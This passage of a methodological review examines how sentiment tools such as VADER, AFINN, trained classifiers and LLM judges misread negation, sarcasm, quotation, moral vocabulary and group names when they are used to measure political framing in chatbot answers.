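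Language models also repeat themselves more than people do. If a model answers the same prompt 50 times, leaving out one answer won't remove a phrase that appears in the other 49. The correction would work only if researchers treated all the answers to a prompt as one speaker's words and left them out together.

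## When do negation, sarcasm and quotation reverse the score?

A count of partisan phrases doesn't show whether a writer asserts a phrase, denies it or attributes it to an opponent. Tone scores have the same weakness. Even if every word in "not a disaster" has a sensible rating, the whole phrase can still get a misleading one.

### Negation in a word list

VADER can score a modest claim as praise, such as a minister's statement that a reform was "not a disaster". Its word list gives "disaster" a score of −3.1, and its negation rule multiplies that by −0.74, which reverses and slightly weakens it to 2.29. The compound score formula converts this to +0.51, which is positive under both published cut-offs and higher than the +0.44 for "good".

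The rule treats denying a quality as asserting most of its opposite, so negating a stronger word produces a stronger score. "Not great" usually means mediocre, yet it scores −0.51, almost as low as "horrible" at −0.54. "Not okay" is often a more serious complaint than "not great", but it scores only −0.17 because "okay" is a weak word.

Small changes in phrasing can also switch the rule off. The scores below follow from the code by Hutto and colleagues:

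| Phrase | Compound score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| "a disaster" | −0.62 | Uses the word's full value |
| "not a disaster" | +0.51 | Multiplies the value by −0.74 |
| "hardly a disaster" | −0.59 | Treats "hardly" like "slightly" and moves the value by 0.293 |
| "did not say that the launch was a disaster" | −0.62 | Never reaches "not" |

The last phrase fails because the program checks only the previous three words, skipping one-letter words such as "a". The same happens with "Officials did not find that the vote was rigged". The three words before "rigged" are "the", "vote" and "was", so the sentence gets the same score as "Officials found that the vote was rigged".

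This version of VADER does not list "no" as a negation. Its lexicon scores "no" as a negative word, at about −1.2. "It was no disaster" therefore scores −0.74, lower than "It was a disaster", although it means the same as "It was not a disaster". Chatbots often write "There is no evidence that" when they correct a false claim, and there too "no" lowers the score instead of reversing the scores of the words that follow.

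In a sample of 800 tweets, Hutto and Gilbert reported that checking the three words before an emotional word catches nearly 90 percent of the cases where negation reverses the sentiment. The share is probably lower in a chatbot's longer sentences, where a negation in the main clause can apply to an emotional word much further on.

The program can also apply a negation to an unrelated emotional word. It removes full stops before it checks the preceding words for negations, so in "Did the plan work? It did not. Horrible queues followed." it applies "not" to "horrible" and scores the text at +0.43. Splitting the text into sentences first prevents this error.

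A score that treats a text as a set of separate words ignores negation. This applies to the GDELT Project's version of VADER, to averages of NRC valence scores, and to the arousal metric that compares a summary with an expert's neutral reference. Under the arousal metric, if a model writes that a law is "not controversial" and the expert doesn't use the word, "controversial" still adds 0.89 to the model's total. If the expert writes that an event was not a riot, a model can call it a riot without penalty.

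### Negation in trained classifiers

A classifier that reads whole sentences should do better, since it can learn which words a negation applies to. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with CheckList, a tool that generates many simple sentences from a template. They tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two research classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table shows the lowest and highest failure rates in each group:

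| Example | Correct label | Commercial services | Research classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8–54.2% | 2.6–13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 90.4–100% | 7.2–84.8% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4–100% | 30.2–74.0% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | Negative | 81.6–96.8% | 54.8–55.4% |

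The two research classifiers were 92.7 and 94.8 percent accurate on ordinary film reviews, so a good overall result can hide a serious weakness. The question followed by "No" matters most for chatbots, which often write this way ("Was the vote rigged? No."). The systems tested are now old, and the researchers chose the templates to expose faults, so the failure rates on those templates don't estimate how often a classifier fails on real text.

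The gap between ordinary and difficult sentences persisted in later tests. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested two classifiers that were over 90 percent accurate on the standard film reviews, but only 46.9 and 70.5 percent accurate on one harder set of sentences. Both classifiers also had trouble when a writer first gave a negative opinion and then withdrew it.

Many recent studies of framing use a general-purpose language model to label tone instead. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models handle small changes to a sentence. They added negation to sentences from film reviews, using words such as "not" and "seldom" or a negative prefix or suffix, and had people label the new versions. They then counted how often a model was right about one version and wrong about the other.

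With negation, this happened in 20.8 to 25.0 percent of pairs for three older models trained for the task and in 15.6 to 17.7 percent for five large language models, including 16.7 percent for GPT-5. Spelling mistakes affected no model in more than 6 percent of pairs, and did not affect GPT-5 in any. Warning GPT-5 that a sentence now contained a negation did not change its result.

These figures also count pairs where the model was wrong about the original and right about the negated version, so they are not error rates. With about 100 pairs, the true figure for GPT-5 could plausibly be from 10.5 to 25.4 percent, so the test can't rank the language models. Otmakhova and colleagues also discarded sentences that people labelled neutral. This probably removed many mild denials like "not a disaster", which are common in political answers.

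Newer models still make errors with negation, at least in tasks other than sentiment scoring. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. The eight models tested ranged from 37 to 71 percent, and they repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

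We can't turn these percentages into error rates for sentiment, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, unlike an ordinary sentence such as "The reform was not a disaster." However, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a similar pattern, with most of the models it tested almost perfect on positive prompts and clearly worse on negated ones, even though their internal activity responded to the negation.

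The form of a negation can matter too. In tests of logical reasoning, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly between negations made with a prefix and those made with the word "not". If the same is true of sentiment, a language model judge could score "unfair" and "not fair" differently, and a difference in style between two chatbots would look like a difference in tone.

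### Sarcasm

*Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016) describes sarcasm as negative sentiment under a positive surface. VADER gives the complaint "Oh great, another Monday" a score of +0.62 because "great" is the only word it scores. A program can detect negation by searching for "not", but nothing in this sentence marks the reversal, so the reader has to know how people feel about Mondays. VADER's code includes one sarcastic idiom, "yeah right", with a score of −2.

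Most research measures whether a system can recognize sarcasm, rather than whether it scores the tone correctly. The two are related, because a system that takes a sarcastic remark literally will usually get its tone wrong. *Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering* (2025) tested four simple statistical models on comments without the surrounding conversation. Half the comments were sarcastic, and the models were right 54 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

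Language models have had mixed results at detecting sarcasm. In a 2023 test that *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) describes, ChatGPT labelled as sarcastic 28 of 50 headlines from the satirical site The Onion and 7 of 50 serious headlines from HuffPost. An earlier system built for this task had reached 89.7 percent accuracy on the full dataset. *Commander-GPT* (2025), which studied sarcasm in text and images together, reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often did poorly and sometimes did little better than guessing. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that making models larger does not by itself ensure that they understand sarcasm. These tests used older models, and current ones may do much better.

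In the data from Shroff (2026), *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, a classifier's confidence differed too little between sarcastic and other tweets to be a useful filter for sarcasm. The classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, had an average confidence of 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others. Shroff takes the drop as a sign that the confidence score reflects the classifier's uncertainty. The drop is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.17 within each group, so any cut-off that removed most of the sarcastic tweets would also remove most of the sincere ones.

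Setting aside doubtful cases worked better on ordinary restaurant and service reviews. When Shroff removed the 14 percent of reviews for which the classifier's confidence was below 0.6, accuracy on the rest rose from 82.2 to 88.9 percent. Shroff chose the cut-off using the same reviews, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. In a comparison of models, if the classifier is less certain about one model's answers, the filter will also remove more of them and leave an unrepresentative sample.

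Sarcasm's effect on the average score depends on how often it occurs, and none of these studies counted it in chatbots' answers. It is probably rare when someone asks an assistant to explain a policy, since developers train assistants to answer plainly. Suppose a tool scores each sarcastic sentence at +0.6 instead of −0.6, an error of 1.2. If 1 percent of sentences are sarcastic, the average will be too high by only 0.012. If the prompt asks for satire or a late-night comedian's voice and 20 percent of sentences are sarcastic, the average will be too high by 0.24.

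Satire can also distort a comparison between targets. If a model mocks one party with lines like "What a brilliant plan" and the other with plain insults, it will appear to favour the first party on a tone score, although a reader would see that it attacks both.

### Whose opinion is it?

"Critics call the policy a disgrace" reports an opinion, while "The policy is a disgrace" expresses one. "Disgrace" has the same value in a lexicon either way, so the model gets a negative score for reporting someone else's opinion. Balanced answers to political questions contain many such sentences because they set out what each side believes.

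Quotation marks do little to help VADER detect mockery. The R version removes them by default, according to its manual, hosted by the Colombian university Icesi. The word "great" therefore gets the same positive score whether the writer means it or is mocking it. The NLTK version removes a quotation mark from a word only if there isn't one on the other side too. It scores the phrase "great reform" in quotation marks as usual, but it fails to match "great" in quotation marks on its own and gives it zero.

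Trained classifiers can also confuse one person's opinion with another's. Another CheckList test used sentences in which the writer's opinion should outweigh other people's, such as "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." The three commercial services failed on 45.4 to 68.0 percent of these sentences, and the two research classifiers on 30.0 and 38.8 percent. VADER would label this example correctly, but only because it gives more weight to whatever follows "but". If the writer's opinion came first, VADER would give more weight to the other people's opinion.

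Removing all quotations before scoring would hide bias in what the model chooses to quote. When Fan and colleagues annotated news articles, almost half of the informational bias they found was inside quotations. A model that quotes three critics and one supporter has made a framing choice, even if it never expresses a view. But if the user asked for the critics' arguments, the same quotations merely answer the question. Researchers therefore need to decide whether to measure the model's own wording or its choice of quotations, because a single tone score combines the two.

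### Hedging and concession

Hedges such as "could", "may" and "allegedly" weaken a claim, but VADER has no rule for them. "The plan could be a disaster" scores −0.62, the same as "The plan is a disaster". A model that hedges about a risk will therefore look as negative as one that states it as fact. VADER does adjust for words such as "somewhat" and "slightly", but only by a small amount.

A concession admits a point against the writer's main claim, and its score depends heavily on the conjunction. "The trains are horrible but the roads are good" scores +0.38, while "Although the trains are horrible, the roads are good" scores −0.15, because VADER has a rule for "but" and none for "although". Outputs from two models could therefore make the same concession and score about half a point apart. VADER treats "despite" as a negation, so "despite good results" scores −0.34. The reversed sign is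 often reasonable, since what follows "despite" usually works against the main point.

The rule for "but" also affects answers that report two opinions. "One side calls the law good, but the other calls it horrible" scores −0.59, and swapping the opinions changes the score to +0.38. A score that depends on order isn't necessarily wrong, since order may well influence readers, but a swing of almost a full point is hard to justify when the sentence gives each side one clause and endorses neither.

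A concession can also take up most of an answer. *A Survey on Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification* (2022) calls it "thwarting" when a text's overall sentiment differs from that of most of its content. For example, a chatbot might describe five accusations against a vaccine in detail, then explain in one sentence that the evidence supports none of them. Any method that adds up or averages word scores will score the answer as negative, although its conclusion favours the vaccine.

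Classifiers make similar mistakes when an opinion changes within a sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the five systems failed on 11.0 to 42.2 percent of sentences like "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it".

### Which errors cancel out?

Some of these errors do little harm to a comparison. A tool that misses negations will score "not good" too high and "not horrible" too low, so if a set of answers contains both in similar numbers and strengths, the average will be about right. Errors in a single direction also cancel when two groups are compared, provided the average error is the same in both.

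The comparison fails when one stance needs more of the sentences that the tool misreads. Someone who defends an accused politician usually has to mention the accusation in order to deny it. Suppose 20 percent of the sentences in supporting answers are denials, compared with 5 percent in opposing answers, and the tool scores each denial at −0.6 where readers would call it neutral. The average errors are:

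- Supporting answers: 0.20 × −0.6 = −0.12
- Opposing answers: 0.05 × −0.6 = −0.03

The supporting answers will look 0.09 more negative relative to the opposing ones than they should. That error is larger than the differences in average polarity among the four models in the study of Pakistani languages, which were at most 0.05.

A similar error can arise if one side attracts more false accusations than the other. A model that correctly denies them all will repeat more negative claims about that side, and a tool that misses the denials will score the model's answers as hostile to that side.

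The error can also depend on which model wrote the text. In another part of the study, Shroff had two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-E4B, rewrite the same 5,000 reviews while keeping their sentiment, then checked how often each tool labelled them correctly:

| Tool | Original reviews | Rewritten by Qwen3.5 | Rewritten by Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa | 82.2% | 88.0% | 86.0% |

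VADER was five points more accurate on Qwen's versions than on Gemma's, although both models rewrote the same reviews. Some of the difference may come from rewrites that changed the original sentiment. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong scores were mostly too high or too low, so we can't calculate how far they would shift an average. But anyone using VADER to compare these two models has no good reason to assume that its errors are the same for both.

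As an early check, researchers can count the negations, quotations and hedges in each group of answers. Similar counts make it more plausible that the errors cancel out, but don't prove it. If the counts differ as much as in the example of the accused politician, researchers should read a sample of those sentences before interpreting any gap in tone.

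## When do a grim subject or moral words pass for slant?

A tool that handled every negation and quotation correctly would still score a report on executions lower than a report on schools. Even a neutral writer needs words such as "death", "murder" and "victim" to describe an execution, so topics differ in tone regardless of framing. Moral words also have a tone, which can make one side of a dispute look more positive than the other.

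### Grim subjects

An expanded version of *AFINN*, Nielsen's (2011) word list, gives −3 to both "guilty" and "crime", and +2 to both "help" and "improve". So "The court found the man guilty of the crime" scores −6 and "The school will help children improve" scores +4, though neither sentence takes a side. The list also gives +2 to "appealing", which raises the score of a sentence about a prisoner appealing a verdict.

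The strongly negative scores for blasphemy laws and the death penalty in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* may also reflect grim subject matter rather than slant. Headlines about abortion were overwhelmingly negative too, while those about education, welfare and language policy were generally hopeful. The researchers present this pattern as stylistic bias. But headlines about the death penalty have to mention death, and headlines about blasphemy laws are likely to mention accusations and punishments. A careful newspaper's headlines might well show the same pattern, and the study has no neutral headlines to compare with the models' output.

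The prompts may have added to the difference. For language policy, one prompt asked for headlines supporting regional languages and the other for headlines supporting a single national language, so both sides had something to praise. For the death penalty, one prompt asked for headlines supporting it and the other for headlines opposing it.

On blasphemy laws, the study's labels also conflict. Its English table lists reforming the laws as the supporting side, but the Urdu prompt for that side is a request for strong support of strict laws. Anyone who used the English labels to compare the tone of the two sides would attribute each side's tone to the other.

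When two models write the same number of texts on the same topics, much of the topic's own tone cancels out. It doesn't cancel completely, because a topic contains many subjects. Suppose two models both score −0.5 when they write about an execution and 0 when they write about a vote in parliament. Model A gives 60 percent of its death penalty headlines to executions and model B gives 30 percent:

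- Model A: 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30
- Model B: 0.3 × −0.5 = −0.15

Model A scores as more negative because it writes about executions more often, although both models describe each kind of event in the same tone. The gap is misleading if the researcher wants to measure word choice. But framing also includes the selection of aspects, and a model that often writes about executions may be framing the death penalty. Asking both models about the same execution would remove the gap, but it would also remove any evidence of which events each model writes about when the prompt doesn't specify one.

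### Tone and stance in three political debates

Tone can also mislead when every text is about the same subject. Bestvater and Monroe, in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, tested how well tone reveals a writer's opinion. One of their datasets contains 3,660 tweets from 2018 about Brett Kavanaugh, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court became bitterly disputed after a professor accused him of sexual assault. Two people labelled the tweets for general tone and for stance on his confirmation:

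| Stance on the confirmation | Positive tone | Negative tone | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 521 | 1,467 | 74% |
| Oppose | 391 | 1,281 | 77% |

Both sides were angry. Kavanaugh's supporters attacked the allegations and the delay, while his opponents attacked him and his defenders. The correlation between tone and stance was 0.03, so a tweet's tone was almost no help in guessing its author's opinion.

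The correlation was higher, at 0.42 to 0.48, in tweets about the Women's March, a protest held the day after Donald Trump took office in 2017. Even there, 63 percent of the tweets with a negative tone came from people who approved of the march. Most tweets overall came from supporters, many of whom were afraid for their rights or angry about the election.

The third dataset contains 7,146 survey answers that mention Trump. The survey asked people what about American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. Bestvater and Monroe inferred each answer's tone from the question and its stance from whether the respondent approved of Trump. The two labels correlated at 0.51.

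They then tested several tools on both tasks, including BERT classifiers trained on labels for either tone or stance. The table gives F1 scores, and random guessing would score about 0.5:

| Tool | Trump answers: tone | Trump answers: stance | Kavanaugh tweets: tone | Kavanaugh tweets: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.754 | 0.514 |
| BERT trained on tone | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.954 | 0.582 |
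| BERT trained on stance | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.576 | 0.938 |

On the Kavanaugh tweets, the BERT model trained on tone was excellent at recognizing tone but only slightly better than guessing at recognizing stance. A more accurate sentiment classifier would not have solved the problem. The tweets contained enough information to identify the author's stance, since the same kind of model scored 0.938 when trained on stance labels.

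VADER's scores depend partly on how Bestvater and Monroe treated texts that contained no words from its list. About half of the Trump answers had none, and the researchers gave each of those a random label. When they dropped these texts instead, VADER's scores on the Trump answers rose to 0.778 for tone and 0.670 for stance. VADER was worse at stance than at tone under every method they tried.

Keeping only texts with a strong tone didn't help with the Kavanaugh tweets either. The correlation between tone and stance was 0.05 for tweets with moderate VADER scores and 0.03 for those with extreme scores.

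People also found stance easier to label than tone. Two coders read a sample of 200 Kavanaugh tweets and agreed on the stance of 98 percent and the tone of 81 percent. The 81 percent overstates their agreement on tone, because most of the tweets were so clearly negative that even careless coders would often have matched. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.95 for stance and 0.30 for tone. The coders agreed that one tweet opposed Kavanaugh but disagreed on its tone: "Congratulations, Brett Kavanaugh! You've just won yourself another investigation."

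Such errors can change a study's conclusions. When Bestvater and Monroe used the tone-trained BERT model to measure support for Kavanaugh, the relationship between support and political ideology disappeared. A researcher would have concluded that conservatives disliked him about as much as liberals did.

People wrote these texts, and a chatbot's answer to a neutral question is usually calmer than a tweet. The three correlations also range from almost zero to moderate, so no single correction would work for every topic. Researchers who want to use tone as a substitute for stance would have to measure how closely the two correlate on each topic in their own outputs.

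### Asking a language model for "sentiment"

Using a language model as the judge doesn't settle whether the score measures stance or emotional valence. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B three separate prompts for each text. One asked for its stance, one for its emotional valence and one for its sentiment, which was left undefined.

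On 2,390 tweets about politicians that people had labelled for stance, all three models did best with the stance prompt, less well with the sentiment prompt and worst with the valence prompt. The models' sentiment labels matched their valence labels much more often than their stance labels. Burnham estimates that a researcher who asks for sentiment to measure opinion will get the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. On another 2,000 tweets, which people had labelled for valence, the valence prompt worked slightly better than the sentiment prompt.

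The models are now old and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the word "sentiment" is still ambiguous. A prompt should name the quantity the researcher wants, such as the text's attitude toward a particular law. The confusion also goes beyond prompts. *Stay Tuned*, an article on stance detection, lists adding up word scores as one of the three main ways researchers estimate stance.

### Scoring the target

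Measuring sentiment toward one named target avoids some of these errors, but the researcher still has to know which side the target belongs to. When Bang and colleagues found negative sentiment toward bans on same-sex marriage and positive sentiment toward same-sex couples, both expressed the same stance. One way to combine such results is to reverse the sign for targets that supporters oppose:

support = average of (side × sentiment toward the target)

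Here, side is +1 for a target that supporters favour and −1 for one they oppose. If a model's sentiment is +0.6 toward couples and −0.6 toward bans, the plain average is 0, but the signed average is 0.6.

Some targets have no fixed side. The Supreme Court may rule for same-sex marriage in one headline and against it in another, so a researcher would have to assign its side headline by headline. A model can also express a stance through its choice of whom to report on, without judging that target. Bang and colleagues found that models opposed to the death penalty often mentioned Pope Francis, as in "Pope Francis Calls on Nations to Abolish Death Penalty, Citing Inhumanity". A target-level classifier could reasonably label that headline neutral toward the Pope.

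Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, measured hostility toward a particular American party more directly. They had GPT-3.5 summarize each tweet, identify the party it was mainly about, and decide whether it expressed aversion to that party. GPT-3.5 then compared these descriptions two at a time and chose the one that showed more aversion. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into scores:

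log(odds that tweet A shows more aversion than tweet B) = score of A − score of B

A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance, that the judge picks A. Using a cut-off on this scale, Wu and colleagues sorted the tweets about as accurately as a classifier trained on 3,000 hand-labelled tweets, with far fewer labels. Asking about a specific party kept a grim subject from counting as hostility by itself, but the score couldn't show whether the hostility was fair.

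### Moral words on both sides

Moral words carry pleasant or unpleasant associations, and opposing sides often use the same ones. Both sides of the abortion debate appeal to rights, either women's rights or the right to life. Supporters of the death penalty want justice for the victim's family, while its critics call executing an innocent man the worst injustice. "Traditional" is praise in a headline about threats to traditional family values but closer to criticism in an argument that the law should move beyond traditional roles.

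If both sides used equally pleasant words equally often, the effect would cancel out in a comparison. Often they don't, and a lexicon may also include one side's favourite terms and leave out the other's. The invented sentences below make matching claims for and against legal abortion. The scores come from the same copy of AFINN as before:

| Side | Sentence | Words with a score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
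| Pro-choice | "Every woman deserves freedom, dignity and health care." | freedom +2, dignity +2, care +2 | +6 |
| Pro-life | "Every unborn child deserves life, dignity and a family." | dignity +2 | +2 |
| Pro-choice | "Abortion bans end women's freedom." | freedom +2 | +2 |
| Pro-life | "Abortion ends innocent lives." | none | 0 |
| Pro-choice | "An abortion ban harms women." | ban −2, harms −2 | −4 |
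| Pro-life | "An abortion harms a child." | harms −2 | −2 |

In the first pair, each sentence names three good things, but the pro-choice one scores four points higher. "Life" and "family" aren't on the list, although most people would surely find them pleasant. In the second pair, the pro-choice sentence scores as positive even though it is an accusation, because the list includes "freedom" but not "end" or "bans". The list does include "ban", so in the third pair the pro-choice sentence scores lower just for naming the policy it opposes.

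The six invented sentences show that a gap of several points can come from which words AFINN includes and from the subjects each side has to mention, but they can't show which side AFINN favours in real text. A larger lexicon would add some of the missing words, but it wouldn't make the two sides' vocabularies equally pleasant. A classifier trained on whole sentences may have learned similar associations from its training data.

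One side may also have to criticize more. Someone who defends an existing law can write about safety and order, while someone who wants to abolish it has to describe the damage it does. If a model presents both arguments faithfully, their tone will then differ, and the difference may reverse in a country where the law is different.

### Subtracting a neutral text

Lee and colleagues ignored words that also appeared in an expert's neutral summary, so that grim subjects wouldn't count as slant. A simpler version, for ordinary tone scores, is to subtract the score of a neutral text on the same topic. If a model's headlines about the death penalty average −0.50 and neutral headlines average −0.45, only the remaining −0.05 might be slant.

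Subtraction makes topics easier to compare, but it can't remove a gap between two sides of one topic. If *A* and *B* are the average scores for the two sides and *R* is the score of the neutral text, then:

(*A* − *R*) − (*B* − *R*) = *A* − *B*

The neutral score drops out. In the first pair of abortion sentences, the pro-choice side stays four points ahead whatever neutral text we subtract.

Ignoring individual words, as Lee and colleagues do, can change the gap, though not always for the better. A neutral report on an abortion case will probably not call anyone innocent, so an argument that does may still score higher for it. If the expert writes "abortion rights groups", one side's term is ignored while the other side's may still count.

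As a check, researchers could replace each side's moral terms with neutral ones and score the texts again. If the gap between the two sides' scores disappears, it came from those terms, and the researchers would know which words to examine. The gap could still be meaningful, since moral judgement is part of framing.

### Counting moral words separately

Moral lexicons sort words by the kind of moral concern they express, which a tone score can't do. The best known is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek introduced in 2009. It covers five concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each has a list of virtue words and a list of vice words, such as "protect" and "kill" for care. The dictionary puts "rights" and "justice" under fairness, "traditional" under authority and "innocent" under purity.

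A program counts the words from each of the dictionary's lists and divides each count by the length of the text. Suppose two 200-word answers about the death penalty have the same tone score, but one contains six fairness words and no authority words, while the other contains six authority words and no fairness words. Their fairness rates are 3 percent and 0, so the dictionary detects a difference in framing that the tone score does not.

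According to moral foundations theory, American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly. If this is right, a tone score could favour one side just because the words for some foundations are more pleasant than those for others. Reporting the foundations separately would show this.

Like a polarity lexicon, the dictionary doesn't account for negation or context. It counts "innocent" as a purity word even when a lawyer only means that a client didn't commit the crime. It also has no category for liberty, so it can miss appeals to freedom and choice, which are central to the pro-choice argument.

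The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Frederic Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, uses probabilities instead of fixed lists. A large group of people highlighted passages in news articles that expressed a particular moral foundation. Each word's score for a foundation reflects how often the word appeared in passages highlighted for that foundation, so "protect" can count strongly toward care and weakly toward authority.

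The extended dictionary also gives each word a sentiment score for every foundation, to separate virtue from vice. These scores come from running VADER on the highlighted passages, so they include VADER's errors. If a text's VADER score agrees with its virtue and vice scores, that agreement is not independent confirmation of the result.

### FrameAxis

FrameAxis, a method that Haewoon Kwak and colleagues published in 2021, measures where a text falls between two opposite ideas. It uses word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "harm" from the vector for "care" gives a direction, or axis. Each word in the text then gets a score *c*, the cosine similarity between its vector and the axis. The score is positive for words closer to "care" and negative for words closer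 to "harm". The method produces two numbers:

bias = average of *c* over all the words in the text

intensity = average of (*c* − baseline)² over all the words in the text

The baseline is the average *c* for the whole collection of texts. Suppose it is 0. One short text has two words at +0.3 and two at −0.3, and another has four words at 0. Both texts have a bias of 0, but the first has an intensity of 0.09 and the second has an intensity of 0. The first text is strongly related to care and harm without leaning toward either, which an average tone score would not show.

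FrameAxis scores every word that has a vector, so it can register moral terms that a dictionary leaves out. But its axes also reflect tone. "Care" is pleasant and "harm" is unpleasant, so a bias toward "harm" may mostly repeat what a sentiment score would show. A neutral report on an execution will also lean toward "harm", so researchers still need to compare texts on the same subject. Like the dictionaries, FrameAxis ignores word order.

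### Labelling the moral frame

Researchers can also have a model label the frame of each headline as a whole. The Pakistani study did this with GPT-3.5, using a standard set of 15 frames that includes morality, economics, and fairness and equality. The score for a frame is the share of headlines that use it. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on the morality frame, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek tended to use policy frames. Bang and colleagues used the same set of frames to compare four models on same-sex marriage, and found that the models differed most in how often they framed it as a matter of fairness and equality.

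These shares describe the models' approach to an issue much more directly than average tone does. They don't identify the side a headline takes, because a supporter of same-sex marriage can demand equal treatment for couples and an opponent can demand it for religious objectors. They also depend on how well GPT-3.5, now an old model, recognized the frames. In the Pakistani study, people checked a sample of its labels, and the researchers report a kappa above 0.7, which is good agreement but leaves room for errors on particular topics.

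## Do the scores treat groups and languages alike?

Two sentences with the same topic and the same emotional words can get different tone scores because one uses the name Amanda and the other uses Latoya. When a study compares a model's answers about different people or in different languages, the scoring tool can therefore create the difference the study reports.

### When only a name or an age changes

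Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested this in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* with 8,640 short sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and changed only the person. Some versions replaced "mom" with "dad", and others used first names common among African Americans or European Americans. Fifty teams in a competition to predict emotion in tweets ran their 219 systems on the sentences without knowing the sentences' purpose.

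Of the 36 systems that predicted valence, 29 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names and 4 to sentences with African American names. For gender, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men. The average shifts were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the net effect was smaller because each average left out the pairs that shifted the other way. The largest single shift was 0.34. Even small shifts matter when models differ as little as they did in the study of Pakistani languages.

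Age can have a similar effect. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers and replaced "old" with "young". They reported that 15 tools, including VADER and AFINN, were 66 percent more likely to score the "young" sentences as positive than the originals. That figure describes word lists better than trained classifiers, because their regression multiplies the effect by 0.59 for trained tools, which gives 1.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.98, or almost no effect.

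Trained classifiers can still learn the bias from their examples. Díaz and colleagues trained one on more than a million tweets, and it labelled sentences containing "young" as positive 13.6 percent more often than matching sentences containing "old". When they removed the tweets containing either word and retrained it, the difference fell to 1.2 percent.

### Current classifiers

The tools in both studies are now old, but newer ones have the same fault. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, tested 14 popular classifiers. On the 2018 corpus, the classifiers failed 4.7 percent of the gender tests and 7.2 percent of the race tests. A failure meant that changing the group moved the score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also had language models write longer, more varied sentences that drew on stereotypes:

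| What changed | Number of groups compared | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5.8% |
| Age | 3 | 11.0% |
| Race | 5 | 11.2% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% |
| Religion | 4 | 17.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% |
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% |

A sentence failed if any two of its versions got clearly different scores, so a test with more groups had more chances to fail. This may partly explain the low rate for gender. The rates also don't show which groups scored lower, so we can't use them to calculate how far a group's average would shift.

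Names can also suggest a nationality. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, replaced the names of people in English tweets with common names from 15 countries. A widely used sentiment classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa then labelled more tweets as negative for every country. The increase was 5.0 percent for American names, 7.9 percent for Indian names and 3.4 percent for Polish names. The replacement probably made the tweets less natural, since even American names had an effect, so only the differences between countries are evidence of bias. Those differences were much larger for an emotion classifier, which detected anger 60 percent more often with Moroccan names and 4 percent more often with American ones.

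### Politicians' names

Names also affect the sentiment labels that language models assign, which matters most when a study compares politicians. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news. One sentence says that the politician "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". The researchers chose sentences that would still make sense with another name, so changing the name should not change the correct label.

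They measured how much the labels varied with entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label:

inconsistency = average over sentences of [−Σ *p*(label) × log *p*(label)]

Here *p*(label) is the share of names for which the model gave that label. If a model labels a sentence neutral for 80 percent of the names and negative for the other 20 percent, the entropy is 0.72 with base-2 logarithms. The researchers tested seven models in six languages, and all 42 combinations were inconsistent. The models gave more positive labels to politicians on the left and in the centre, and more negative ones to those on the right and far right. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

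One of the seven models was GPT-4o-mini, which Rozado used to label sentiment toward public figures. Elbouanani and colleagues found that it favoured politicians from left-wing, socially liberal parties even when the sentences were otherwise identical. Some of the left lean Rozado reported may therefore come from the labeller. The labeller's bias can't so easily explain why the lean was weaker in base models, because GPT-4o-mini labelled their answers too.

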